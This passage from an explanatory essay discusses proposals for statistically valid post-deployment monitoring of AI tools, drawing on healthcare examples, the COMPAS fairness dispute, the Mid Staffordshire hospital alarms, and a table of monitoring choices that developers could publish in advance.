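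### Proposals for statistically valid monitoring

Some researchers want rules like these to become standard for AI. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. The checks that clinicians do make are often manual, occasional and based on average performance. Dolin and colleagues call a method statistically valid if its error rates are known under stated assumptions and others can reproduce it.

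One proposal is a sequence of tests. The first checks whether the patients or their data have changed since release. If so, the next checks whether the tool's performance has fallen by more than a preset margin. For example, if a hospital accepted a loss of two percentage points from an initial accuracy of 90%, the alarm would sound only if there were strong evidence of a larger loss. A final step searches for the patients most affected.

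They also suggest testing performance against an absolute minimum. Otherwise, a tool could lose one point with every update and still pass a test that only requires it to stay within two points of the previous version.

The main obstacle is getting the right answer for each case, which in medicine may arrive months later or require an expensive examination. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing the most informative cases to check, or using substitutes such as billing codes, but billing codes helped make Epic's first sepsis model look better than it was. Detecting gradual decline in a small group also remains unsolved, and such decline may be the most important kind of harm from chatbots. The proposal deliberately leaves out language models, whose varied replies are harder to mark right or wrong.

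*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) extends the idea to AI in general. It proposes expressing each desired property, such as fairness or safety, as a limit that a system must not cross, then continuously estimating the risk that the system has crossed it.

COMPAS, a tool American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, shows both the value and the limits of raising alarms by rule. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for both groups. An auditing tool has since confirmed both claims. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, and no statistical test could determine which one the courts should adopt.

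American employment law offers some numerical standards for fairness, but Vadlamani and colleagues note that much work on AI safety still assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". A preset rule is meant to replace that kind of judgment. Both papers argue for a method, but neither tests whether it would catch harm to chatbot users sooner than current practice does.

### Publishing the choices in advance

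A developer that wants a reassuring chart has many ways to produce one, but far fewer if it has to publish its choices before it sees the results.

| Choice | How it could hide harm | What to publish first |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | Count only the most explicit cases | A definition, with examples, and who will apply it |
| The normal rate | Use an unusually bad month | The period and the data |
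| The rise to detect | Look only for a tenfold increase | The smallest rise that matters and the expected delay |
| The threshold | Set it so high that it never sounds | The average time to a false alarm |
| Risk adjustment | Decide later that new users were high-risk | The formula |
| The groups | Merge a failing group with a healthy one | The full list |
| The response | Explain the alarm away | Who investigates, and by when |

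Publishing a choice before there are results lets outsiders object to it without reacting to those results, though it doesn't make the choice a good one. Suppose a developer announced a threshold of 12 for reviewers who check 1,000 conversations a day. Anyone could calculate that a doubling would take about a month to detect and that a false alarm would happen about once in 1,800 years. They could reasonably ask why the developer was so worried about false alarms.

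Developers will sometimes need to change a rule, such as when a new kind of harm appears. They could publish each change with a date and a reason, and run the old and new rules side by side for a few months, as they might when replacing a classifier.

The response to an alarm is the hardest part to decide in advance. From mid-2007, several alarms were raised about Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital organisation, and its managers repeatedly blamed the way staff had coded the records. The regulator began an investigation in March 2008 and found sustained excess deaths, particularly among emergency patients, and a long list of organisational failures. The managers' explanation was believable because it is often true. In the year to July 2008, the regulator checked whether coding or unusual patients could explain 85 alerts, and it pursued only 42 of them with the hospitals concerned.

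Someone still has to judge whether an alarm is real, but a rule can limit how long that takes and who decides, as it does in England's maternity units.

The regulator also tested its own rules for choosing which hospitals to inspect. Each hospital organisation declared whether it met a set of standards, and statisticians compared the declarations with other data to pick the organisations whose declarations were most doubtful. Inspectors visited those organisations and a random selection of the rest. In 2006 they rejected 26% of the declarations they checked in the high-risk group and 13% in the random group. The rule was much better than chance at finding unjustified declarations, but it missed some that inspectors found on the random visits.
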